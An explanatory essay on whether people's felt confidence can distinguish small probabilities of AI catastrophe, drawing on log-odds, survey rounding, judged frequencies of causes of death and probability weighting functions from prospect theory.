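# Whether felt confidence can distinguish small probabilities of catastrophe

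## What it means for a feeling to tell 0.1, 1 and 10 percent apart

People often give a single percentage for the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some build the number from a model or from a chain of separately estimated steps. Many start with how likely the catastrophe feels and then look for a number to match. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped create modern neural networks, put the chance of AI systems taking over at about 10 to 20 percent in an April 2025 interview. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported that he called this a "wild guess". He sounded surer of a much looser claim, that the probability very likely lies between 1 and 99 percent.

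Someone who says the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent might have said 10 percent or 0.1 percent on the basis of the same feeling. People do defend estimates this far apart. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described two groups whose estimates of the risk from AI were 25 percent and 0.1 percent and barely converged over 50 to 100 hours of work. A gap that stable is hard to explain as random noise. But it leaves open whether a sceptic who said 0.1 percent could have distinguished that feeling from one that warranted 1 percent, and Karger conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

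### Credence, felt confidence and two separate skills

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Felt confidence is the immediate sense of how likely something is, before any calculation. Dread is different from felt confidence. A nervous flyer can dread a crash while correctly sensing that crashes hardly ever happen.

A person's credence can differ from how confident they feel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written that his gut was comparatively sceptical about AI doom, and that he came to give his gut less weight. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, went further in 1926 and denied that degrees of belief are feelings at all, since the beliefs people hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, concedes the point about feelings but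 still thinks people can find out their credences by introspection, for instance by noticing whether they would say "probably" or "a slim chance". Giving a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent means being 99.9 percent confident that it won't happen, and Ramsey thought beliefs that strong often came with practically no feeling. If he was right, people might not be able to tell 0.1 percent from one in a million by how confident they feel.

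Philosophers also disagree about what a credence is. It may be a basic state of mind, or it may reduce to a belief about a probability, a view that Lennertz (2025) describes. On the second view, a person could have a credence of 0.001 just by believing that the chance is one in a thousand, without any corresponding feeling.

Resolution and calibration are different skills that are easy to confuse. Resolution is the smallest difference in probability that a person can reliably detect. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose the chance of a storm in a town is 10 percent on a third of days, 1 percent on another third and 0.1 percent on the rest. A forecaster who says 3.7 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, because storms come on 3.7 percent of days, but she cannot tell the three kinds of day apart. Her colleague always says 20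 percent on the first kind of day, 5 percent on the second and 2 percent on the third. He distinguishes all three kinds but is poorly calibrated, because each of his estimates is too high.

Something like the colleague's pattern appears in the laboratory. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, 22 people watched a changing display and reported the relative frequency it had last shown. Each person's reports correlated with the true values at above 0.71, yet most people overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. This is decent evidence that people can tell frequencies apart without estimating them accurately, but weak evidence about very small frequencies, because a correlation across a wide range can stay high even if someone confuses everything below 5 percent.

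### The same three numbers on two scales

Probabilities of 10 and 1 percent differ by 9 percentage points, while 1 and 0.1 percent differ by only 0.9. The two gaps are nearly equal in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A probability of 10 percent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. For small probabilities, the odds nearly equal the probability, so dividing the probability by ten lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

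| Probability | Odds | Gap from the row above, in percentage points | Log-odds | Gap from the row above, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | – | −2.20 | – |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9 | −4.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.9 | −6.91 | 2.31 |

Which scale is right depends on the question. Percentage points are the right unit for measuring how many catastrophes a policy prevents on average. By that measure, cutting a risk from 10 percent to 1 percent does ten times as much good as cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Log-odds are the right unit for evidence. A finding ten times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.3 to the natural log-odds from any starting point.

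Whether a feeling can tell these probabilities apart depends partly on whether felt confidence follows percentage points or log-odds, if it follows either. If it rises evenly with percentage points and can only register steps of 5 points, 10 and 1 percent feel different, but 1 and 0.1 percent do not. If it follows log-odds and registers steps of one unit, both differences are easy to feel, and about equally easy.

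Log-odds have some intuitive support. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, points out that on the ordinary scale 1 percent is about as far from one in a million as 11 percent is from 10, although the first gap feels far bigger. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his probability textbook, wrote that the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 meant little to him but became clear when he rewrote them as 30 and 40 decibels of evidence (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). He connected this effect with the Weber–Fechner law, the rule of thumb that sensation grows with the logarithm of a stimulus, and guessed that one decibel is about the smallest change in plausibility that intuition can perceive.

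That guess has a wartime history. The mathematician Alan Turing named the same unit the deciban while breaking German naval codes. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979), who had been Turing's statistical assistant, put the smallest perceptible change at a deciban or half a deciban. If that held for felt confidence in general, it would nearly settle the question. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, so a person could feel the difference between 1 percent and 1.26 percent, and 10 percent would be about ten perceptible steps above 1 percent.

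The evidence for the claim is thin, though. A post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog, *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!*, notes that it is an empirical claim about cognition and that Turing had only the codebreakers' experience to support it. Jaynes relied on introspection. Both he and Good described noticing a *change* as evidence comes in, which may well be easier than judging where an existing belief lies on the scale. Jaynes's example also counts slightly against him, because he felt nothing until he had changed the notation, and the feeling may have come from the new numbers.

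### What a factor of ten changes

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For a loss of fixed size, a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected loss.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1,000 trillion, an arbitrary figure, and a $300 billion precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. If the risk is 1 percent, the precaution lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 trillion, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the benefit is only $100 billion and the precaution fails. If the risk is 10 percent, the benefit is $10 trillion, far more than the cost. The precaution breaks even at a risk of 0.3 percent.

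So the person who runs this test doesn't need to distinguish 4 percent from 10 percent, but does need to know whether the risk is above or below 0.3 percent. That break-even point depends on the other inputs. Anyone who counts the loss of all future generations will put the damage far above $1,000 trillion, and then the precaution may pass at all three probabilities. A more precise sense of the risk is useful only when the break-even point falls within the range of probabilities consistent with the feeling.

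### Four ways of failing

Four things can go wrong between a person's evidence and the number they state, and an experiment that detects one can easily miss the others.

A person may feel no difference between probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain* (2020) starts from the fact that people round probabilities, treating a 0.89721 chance of winning as 0.9. A brain that stores probabilities with finite precision would treat a whole range of them as the same. If its categories are equally wide, 16 are enough to separate 10 percent from 1 percent, but 1 percent and 0.1 percent still share a category. If the number of categories keeps doubling, those two first separate at 128. Making the categories narrower near zero would help far more than adding evenly spaced ones, so whether a person can tell small probabilities apart depends heavily on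 how the mind spaces its categories.

A person may also feel the differences but compress them, so that large differences between true probabilities produce only small differences in response. Compression is commonly described as a straight-line relationship between the log-odds of the estimate and the log-odds of the truth, and *Dissecting Bayes* applies this description to people's estimates from samples of points. If someone's estimates always lie halfway, in log-odds, between the truth and 40 percent, true values of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent become estimates of about 21, 8 and 2.5 percent. The estimates stay in the right order, but a hundredfold range shrinks to less than tenfold, and this person would approve the $300 billion precaution at a true risk of 0.1 percent, where it fails.

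A steady distortion of this sort becomes serious when feelings are also noisy, since without noise anyone who knew the curve could undo it. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) reviews models in which the brain encodes probabilities with random error on a log-odds scale. If the error in each feeling had a standard deviation of 2.3 on that scale, about the gap between 1 and 0.1 percent, someone comparing the two feelings would rank them correctly about 76 percent of the time. If compression halved the gap and the noise stayed the same, they would be right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

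People can also rank risks correctly by feel but put the wrong numbers on them. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* describes this problem in perception. A stimulus five times as large as another may seem ten times as large in one setting and only twice as large in another, even though it is always clear which is larger. Similarly, a person might reliably feel that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a giant asteroid strike and less likely than a recession, but have no fixed rule for turning that ranking into 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

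Dogramaci treats this as the main challenge for his own view. People can plausibly introspect an ordering among their credences, but it is harder to introspect cardinal structure, such as one credence being twice another. He answers that ordinary speech reveals some of that structure, as when someone says that a die is twice as likely to land on some number from 1 to 6 as to land on an even one. That is reasonable for dice, whose chances divide into equal parts, but he has no worked-out account for a match between a home side and a visiting side, and AI catastrophe looks much more like the match. He also grants that introspection gets less reliable as the gradations get finer.

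Finally, a person may feel a clear difference between these probabilities and put it accurately into numbers, although no evidence supports it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small ones and have a physical model for extrapolating to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have neither a reference class nor such a model, and that their probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related objection to figures such as 15 percent. Researchers can observe how often present methods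 for controlling AI systems fail, but deriving a probability of extinction from those failures requires a series of further judgments about unprecedented events.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who argues that even a Greek exit from the eurozone belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations, but they reply that extinction by AI is far less like anything in the past. Their objection seems strong enough to rule out distinguishing 1 percent from 1.3 percent. It is less clear that it rules out distinguishing 0.1 percent from 10 percent, because weak evidence can support a wide interval that still excludes some numbers. Someone who can justify only "somewhere from 0.5 to 20 percent" has grounds for rejecting 0.1 percent. Measuring people's feelings can't show whether even that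 range is justified, because that depends on facts about AI.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Extinction happens at most once, and it leaves nobody to check the forecasts. Researchers also can't rerun the century a thousand times to see whether catastrophe follows in one run, ten or a hundred. Even for rare events that do recur, scoring takes an enormous number of forecasts. Every study of the question must therefore use one of two indirect methods.

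Some studies offer evidence by analogy. They test people on lotteries, displays, quiz questions or political events, where the experimenter knows the right answer or will learn it, and a reader has to judge how far the results apply to catastrophes. Failures in these studies are more likely to generalize than successes. People who cannot separate 1 percent from 0.1 percent when the relevant frequency is on a screen in front of them would be unlikely to do it for a future technology, whereas those who succeed may be relying on the screen. Even a failure is limited evidence, since a bored volunteer in a laboratory may do worse than a forecaster with years of practice.

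Other studies test consistency by asking people the same question in two forms, or on two occasions, and comparing the answers. This is especially useful for extinction because it doesn't require knowing the true risk. The test can expose errors but can't confirm that an estimate is accurate. If someone says "1 percent" in the morning and "1 in 100,000" in the afternoon, having learned nothing in between, at least one answer is wrong, but the test can't show which is closer to the truth. Someone who says "1 percent" both times may have a steady feeling, or may simply remember their first answer.

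## Tests of how finely people grade and compare chances

### How many grades people can use

Psychologists measured how finely people distinguish simple sensations long before they did the same for confidence. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed studies of absolute judgment, in which a person identifies a single stimulus, such as a tone, without another to compare it with. As experimenters add tones to the set, the information in listeners' answers increases at first and then levels off. Miller called this limit the observer's channel capacity and measured it in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. For tones the limit was about 2.5 bits, enough to identify about six of them reliably.

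If felt confidence had the same ceiling, six equally wide grades would put 10, 1 and 0.1 percent together in the lowest. Six grades spaced evenly in log-odds between 50 percent and one in a million would each span a factor of about ten, and would put the three numbers in different grades. Someone limited to six grades could therefore distinguish these chances, but only if they used every grade for the unlikely half of the scale. The listeners weren't judging probabilities, though, and Miller doubted that the number seven meant much. He suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" behind the seven-point rating scale, the seven categories of absolute judgment and his other examples of seven.

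Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, tested confidence itself without asking anyone for a number. Participants made two perceptual decisions in a row, and whether they got the first one right determined the correct answer to the second. The surer they were of the first answer, the more strongly they should therefore have leaned towards one answer to the second. An ideal reasoner would adjust this lean smoothly to the probability of having been right. The participants did use their confidence to improve their second decisions, but less well than an ideal reasoner would, and a model with a few discrete levels of confidence fitted their choices better than the ideal model did. An early version of the analysis put the number of levels at four or fewer. According to *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential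 decisions*, an informal account of the same work, a distinction between just high and low confidence was enough to explain their choices.

The two to four levels this model needs are far coarser than the sense of plausibility Jaynes thought he had. If the smallest step he could feel were one decibel of evidence, he would have about 20 steps between a pure guess and 99 percent confidence. But confidence in a two-way perceptual choice only runs from 50 percent upwards, so the experiment did not test anything like a 1-in-1,000 chance. It also measured how much confidence people carried into their next decision, and they may have felt finer differences than they used. The result makes a finely graded sense of confidence less plausible in general, but gives little direct evidence about very small probabilities.

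### Rounded answers and the space below 1 percent

Surveys show how people use a probability scale when they have to give a number. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing one's job within a year, or a national economic depression within ten years. People could answer to the nearest 1 percent, but their answers cluster at 0, 50 and 100 and at other multiples of 10 and 5. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found strong evidence of rounding in this survey in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari examined seven waves of the survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that rounding was stable from one wave to the next. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded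 less.

An answer of 50 is especially hard to interpret. Some people seem to use it to mean they have no idea, a hypothesis that Giustinelli and colleagues trace to the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin. Gouret examined three questions from a different survey in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (2016) and concluded that most of the 50s were grossly rounded, so only a wide interval would have been a meaningful answer. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of AI catastrophe could be doing the same.

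People take more care near the ends of the scale. About half of the respondents in the Health and Retirement Study gave finer answers below 25 percent and above 75 percent than in between, and only about 5 percent did the reverse. We would expect this pattern if the difference between 2 and 5 percent felt bigger than the difference between 47 and 50 percent, as it would if felt confidence followed log-odds. The result is mildly encouraging for people who state small probabilities, although the scale allows nothing finer than whole percentages.

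A rounded answer doesn't prove that the person's belief is coarse. Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to keep communication simple or because they have only partial knowledge. If they round for simplicity, their beliefs may be more precise than their answers. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore replace each answer with an interval whose width depends on how that person rounds elsewhere in the survey. If someone always answers in multiples of five, a "5" could mean anything from about 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

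People can't accurately report very small chances on a scale of whole-number percentages. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.1 percent chance must answer either 0, which means it is impossible, or 1, which is ten times too high. If people round to the nearest whole number, every belief below 0.5 percent becomes 0, so 1 in 300 looks the same as 1 in a billion. If they round to the nearest five, everything below 2.5 percent becomes 0. Researchers who use such a scale therefore can't find out whether people feel a difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

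A team interested in health risks tried to fix this by drawing a "magnifying glass" that spread out the range from 0 to 1 percent logarithmically. They asked 207 people (veterans and their families, and university staff and students) to estimate the chances of six events on this scale, on two ordinary linear scales and in a "1 in x" format, and to repeat the estimates about two weeks later. The magnifier produced much lower estimates for rare events. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 percent on the linear scale and about 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier. Estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, didn't change. The "1 in x" format did worst on every measure.

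The thousandfold drop may mean that the magnifier let people express what the linear scale had not, since they presumably knew that sextuplets are far rarer than one birth in a hundred. But they may also have put a mark near the bottom of whatever scale they were given, in which case the scale's layout determined the number. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found evidence of the second effect. In their first study, of 463 undergraduates, some received figures about the risks and others did not. Among those without figures, the magnifier lowered estimates for likely events as well as unlikely ones. It also lowered 222 patients' estimates of their own chances of a heart attack or stroke, which are not small for people with high blood pressure. A scale that only let people express tiny probabilities should not have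 lowered estimates of these larger risks. When the undergraduates received figures, the choice of scale made no difference.

Changing the scale changed one estimate by a factor of a thousand but left the six events in about the same order. People's direct rankings correlated at 0.72 with the rankings implied by their magnifier answers, and about as well with those implied by their linear-scale answers.

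### Which cause of death is more common?

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), the best-known study of how people judge rare events, deliberately separates ranking from estimation. It covers 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone, to heart disease. All but four killed fewer than 0.1 percent of residents per year.

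The researchers formed 106 pairs of causes of death, with true ratios from 1.25 to 1 up to about 100,000 to 1. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to imagine picking one American at random. Participants judged which cause in a pair was more likely to kill that person next year, and how many times more likely it was. The answer sheet showed a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000 to help them estimate the ratio.

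Averaging the published results over pairs with similar true ratios gives a fairly direct measure of resolution:

| True ratio, about | Number of pairs | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 11 | 58% | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 73% | 81% |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 86% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 94% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 96% | 98% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote that people could generally pick the more frequent cause once the true ratio reached 2 to 1, which seems to overstate people's accuracy, given these averages. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the ratio of 1 percent to 0.1 percent, people did clearly better than chance but still chose wrongly about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

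That is close to the 76 percent that random error would produce if each judgment were typically off by a factor of ten. But errors of that size would also give about 92 percent correct at a ratio of 100 and 98 percent at 1,000, and people did worse. Much of the shortfall comes from particular causes of death that most people misjudge. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, yet only 37 percent of students chose it as the more common cause. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but 80 percent of students chose accidents. The League members made much the same mistakes, so averaging more people's answers would not remove them.

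The study also offers some of the best evidence that people judge rare events by ratios. Death rates from all cancers and from heart disease differ by a factor of 2.25, and 55 percent of the students ordered them correctly. Rates for vitamin poisoning and botulism differ by a factor of 2, and 68 percent ordered them correctly, although the gap in percentage points is about 400,000 times smaller. Across all the pairs, accuracy was only slightly higher for more common causes. If people could register only fixed steps in percentage points, they would have had to guess the order of the rarest causes.

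People's estimates of the ratios were much less accurate than their choices. The median student's ratio was typically off by a factor of about 22, and the median League member's by nearly 18. People underestimated large ratios the most. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average estimate was 106 times.

Difficulty with large numbers doesn't explain this compression. When Lichtenstein and colleagues gave other students pairs of English words and asked which was more common in print, the judged ratios rose in step with the true ones, up to ratios in the thousands. Judgments about occupations were more compressed than those about words, but less than those about causes of death. The researchers suggested that the difference came from exposure, since people read thousands of words a day, meet fewer examples of each occupation and encounter death more rarely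 still. If they were right, compression varies with experience and should be worst where people have the least.

The students' judgments show that people can have a consistent sense of how likely things are and still be wrong about which is likelier. Students thought accidents were about 26 times as common as stroke and stroke about 10 times as common as emphysema. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 276, and when the researchers asked students to compare accidents with emphysema directly, the average answer was 269. Individuals were nearly as consistent, with the median person ordering 17 of 18 sets of three causes without contradiction. But stroke was actually more common than accidents.

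### The right order with the wrong numbers

To see which numbers were wrong, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another 74 people to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. They told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

The true figures ran from about one death a year, for vitamin poisoning, to about 1.7 million, for all diseases combined. In the group that heard about motor vehicles, average estimates ran only from 38 to about 87,000, a ratio of about 2,300 to one instead of more than a million to one. In the electrocution group, the ratio was about 7,000 to one. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. This is an error about how often things happen, which is different from the probability weight people give a stated chance when they choose between gambles.

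People can rank two risks correctly and still badly misjudge their size. Measles killed about 5 Americans a year and venomous bites or stings about 48, a tenfold difference. The motor vehicle group estimated 331 and 535. They got the order right, but they overstated measles deaths more than sixtyfold and deaths from bites or stings elevenfold, and their two estimates differed by less than a factor of two. Looking only at the ranking would miss these errors, but a health official who used the estimates to decide whether a measles programme was worth its cost would greatly overestimate its benefit.

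Some of the error came from the single figure the researchers had supplied. Botulism killed about two people a year, but the motor vehicle group estimated 379 and the electrocution group 88. The motor vehicle group also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The order of the estimates hardly changed, since the two groups' averages (in logarithms) correlated at 0.98.

Warning people about the bias did not help either. The researchers showed a new group 19 badly misjudged pairs, along with the earlier students' wrong answers, and asked them to do better. Some also read an explanation of how publicity and vividness distort such judgments. About 54 percent of answers from those who read the explanation were closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52 percent from those who didn't. People couldn't tell by introspection how far to correct their answers, even though the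 warning was reasonable. In 184 days of a local newspaper, homicide accounted for almost ten times as many reported deaths as suicide, although suicide was more common.

These findings suggest asking people for comparisons where possible and calculating the numbers from them. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Judith Selvidge, who had found in a small study that people ordered accidents and crimes fairly well by frequency but estimated their absolute frequencies poorly. She suggested a scale with familiar events as marker points, much as researchers later used death from a bee sting as a reference event when asking about extinction by AI. The method requires markers that people already place in the right order, so lightning and botulism would be a very poor pair.

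### Where a sense of frequency comes from

How far these results extend to an unprecedented event depends on what people rely on to make such judgments. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the 106 comparisons with 45 students in Berlin, using German death rates. The students got 71.2 percent right, very close to the American result from three decades earlier. On these pairs and on further sets of cancers and infectious diseases, most participants usually chose correctly once the true ratio reached about 10 to 1. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the mistakes.

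Hertwig and colleagues then compared four explanations of how people choose. A person might count the cases she recalls among family, friends and acquaintances. She might keep a roughly accurate mental record of how often each cause occurs, with estimates that are skewed towards the average. She might go by how easily the name of the risk comes to mind, which they measured first by newspaper mentions and later by how fast people recognised it. Or she might not know the risk and rely on the average for its category, such as diseases or natural hazards.

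Predictions based on recalled cases and those based on the mental record both typically missed the share of people who chose each risk by about 20 percentage points. Predictions based on ease of recognition or media exposure missed by about 27 points, and those based on category averages by about 29. Hertwig and colleagues think, probably rightly, that people switch between methods and fall back on a vaguer sense of frequency when no case comes to mind.

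Recalled cases help people compare risks because they are real evidence. The number of deaths people could recall in their own circles had a rank correlation of 0.77 with national death rates, and newspaper mentions had a correlation of 0.74. For infectious diseases, many of them very rare, the correlations fell to 0.43 for recalled cases and 0.23 for newspaper mentions.

Absolute estimates were also least accurate for the infections. When Hertwig and colleagues told students the yearly total for each set and asked for individual figures, the average error was about a factor of three for causes of death and about a factor of six for infections. Germany had about one case of diphtheria a year, but the median estimate was 1,000. A factor of three is no worse than the error people make when estimating the populations of countries, so this inaccuracy may not be specific to risk. Hertwig and colleagues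 also attribute part of the overestimation of rare causes to random error, which pulls estimates towards the middle even without systematic bias.

Extinction by AI has never happened, so people have no cases to recall and no frequency to remember. That rules out the two explanations that fitted best. People could still judge its probability by how easily the idea comes to mind, which depends heavily on what they read, or by the category it seems to belong to. Someone who groups it with past scares about new technology starts from a very different average than someone who groups it with the extinctions of other species. People can also reason their way to an estimate, but then the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent has to come from the argument.

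Most people start to choose correctly at a tenfold ratio in these studies, but they would therefore probably need a larger ratio for an event of this kind. The participants were comparing things that happen every year, so they had some chance to learn the rates. They still overestimated the rarest ones by factors of tens or hundreds, and these errors could be detected only because statisticians had counted the deaths.

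## Choices between gambles with small probabilities

Experimenters who use gambles tell people the chance of each outcome, so they don't have to wonder whether people know the true rate. They want to learn how much the stated probability influences people's choices. This influence is called a probability weight, and it can differ from the probability itself. For example, if a 1 percent chance influences someone's choices five times as much as its probability warrants, its weight is 0.05.

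### Working out a weight from one lottery

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, made the best-known measurements of this kind, with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed each student a series of gambles. It displayed each gamble with its expected value (the average payout over many plays) and seven sure amounts of money, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of more closely spaced amounts narrowed down the gamble's cash equivalent, the amount at which the student's preference switched. The students received a flat $25 and didn't play the gambles for real, but Tversky and Kahneman report that real payoffs had made little difference in similar experiments.

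One gamble offered a 1 percent chance of $200. Its expected value was $2, but the median student valued it at $10.

Turning that $10 into a weight requires an assumption about how people value money. If they value $200 exactly 20 times as much as $10, the weight is 1/20, or 0.05. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that value grows a little more slowly than the amount, in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.88. By that estimate, $200 is worth about 14 times as much as $10, so the weight is about 0.07.

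The median student valued a 10 percent chance of the same $200 at $20, only twice the $10 value of a 1 percent chance. This comparison hardly depends on the assumption about money. As long as each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the weight of a 10 percent chance was at most twice the weight of a 1 percent chance.

The results for losses, which are more relevant to catastrophe, were different. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, and a 10 percent chance as equivalent to losing $23, which is close to proportional. But they treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14, nearly five times as much, though the possible loss was only twice as large. Each of these numbers is weak evidence on its own, because only four of the 56 gambles used in the main analysis offered a 1 percent chance of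 a gain or loss and a 99 percent chance of nothing, and the answers were noisy. When the students valued six of the gambles again in another session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

### The curve and where its data stop

To summarise all the choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula for the weight w of a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

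A single parameter, γ (gamma), controls how far the curve bends. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is lower, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The median student's γ was 0.61 for gains.

A 1 percent chance gets a weight of 0.01^0.61 / (0.01^0.61 + 0.99^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.060 / 1.090 = 0.055. The same formula gives a weight of about 0.19 for a 10 percent chance and 0.014 for a 0.1 percent chance. From 0.1 to 10 percent, the probability increases by a factor of 100, but the weight increases by a factor of only about 13.

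For losses, the median γ was 0.69, which gives weights of about 0.17, 0.040 and 0.0084, a twentyfold range. The compression is still strong, but noticeably milder than for gains.

The students never faced a probability below 1 percent, so the weight of 0.014 for a probability of 0.1 percent is an extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman call the formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, a range that also excludes the 1 percent probability with a weight of 0.055. They warn that the function is "not well-behaved near the endpoints".

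*Prospect Theory*, the 1979 paper in which Kahneman and Tversky first set out their theory, provides some direct evidence about 0.1 percent chances. Nearly three-quarters of the participants preferred a 0.1 percent chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to 5 pounds for certain, although the two have the same expected value. When the amounts were losses, 83 percent preferred losing 5 pounds for certain to a 0.1 percent chance of losing 5,000. Most participants therefore gave a 0.1 percent chance more weight than 0.001. But the choices set only a lower limit on that weight, so they fit a weight of 0.003 about as well as one of 0.014.

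In the same paper, participants chose between a 0.2 percent chance of 3,000 pounds and a 0.1 percent chance of 6,000, and 73 percent chose the larger prize. When the chances were 90 and 45 percent, 86 percent chose the smaller, likelier prize. Halving the probability evidently mattered much less when both probabilities were tiny, which hints that people distinguish tiny probabilities less finely than large ones.

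### Another curve through the same points

In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) thought it obvious that the difference between certainty and a coin toss is large, while the difference between one and two chances in a million is negligible. He then looked for a formula that would produce this effect at every level of probability.

His derivation uses a simple assumption about repeated gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a one-half chance of $30,000, and also between a one-half chance of $10,000 and a one-sixth chance of $30,000. For this person, going from certainty to a coin toss costs as much weight, as a ratio, as going from a coin toss to the roll of a die. Prelec assumes that the equivalence survives if the person must win twice in a row, or any number of times in a row, once the prizes are adjusted. Together with some more technical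 conditions, that leads to

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. All such curves cross the line w = p at about 37 percent. With α = 0.65, the value Prelec uses in his graphs, the curve runs very close to Tversky and Kahneman's over most of the range.

On Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve for gains, dividing a very small probability by ten always divides its weight by about four. On Prelec's curve, each further division by ten divides the weight by a smaller factor, which approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. Going from one to two chances in a million raises the weight by about 53 percent on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and by about 20 percent on Prelec's.

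Near zero, Prelec's curve describes a person who can still react to an event being possible but barely reacts to how probable it is. That sounds a lot like some people's attitude to extinction risks. But the curve has this shape because Prelec chose assumptions that match his intuition about tiny chances, not because he measured how people respond to one chance in a million.

### Sensitivity and optimism

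Someone might give a small chance a high weight because they are optimistic about gambles in general and exaggerate every chance of winning by a similar factor, or because they hardly respond to differences between chances. Only the second tendency makes it hard to tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu pulled these causes apart in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* (1999). They asked ten people for the cash equivalents of 165 gambles each, enough to estimate a curve for every person separately. They then described each curve with two parameters:

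w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ

In log-odds this is a straight line with slope γ, which Gonzalez and Wu connect with how well a person discriminates between probabilities. The other parameter, δ (delta), moves the whole line up or down and reflects how attractive the person finds gambling in general. Someone with γ = 1 and δ = 2 doubles all odds, so a tenfold difference in odds stays tenfold. Someone with γ = 0.5 and δ = 1 shrinks a hundredfold difference in odds to a tenfold one.

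For the median data, γ was 0.44 and δ was 0.77, but individual slopes (γ) ranged from about 0.15 to about 0.9. With a slope of 0.15, the difference in odds between a 10 percent and a 0.1 percent chance shrinks to a factor of two, while with a slope of 0.9 it remains about 70. A single curve for everyone hides this variation, which matters most here, although ten participants are too few to show how common either extreme is.

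Here are the weights on each curve, including one chance in a million, where none of the curves has data behind it:

| Stated probability | Tversky and Kahneman, gains | Tversky and Kahneman, losses | Prelec, α = 0.65 | Gonzalez and Wu, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.0084 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00022 | 0.00007 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
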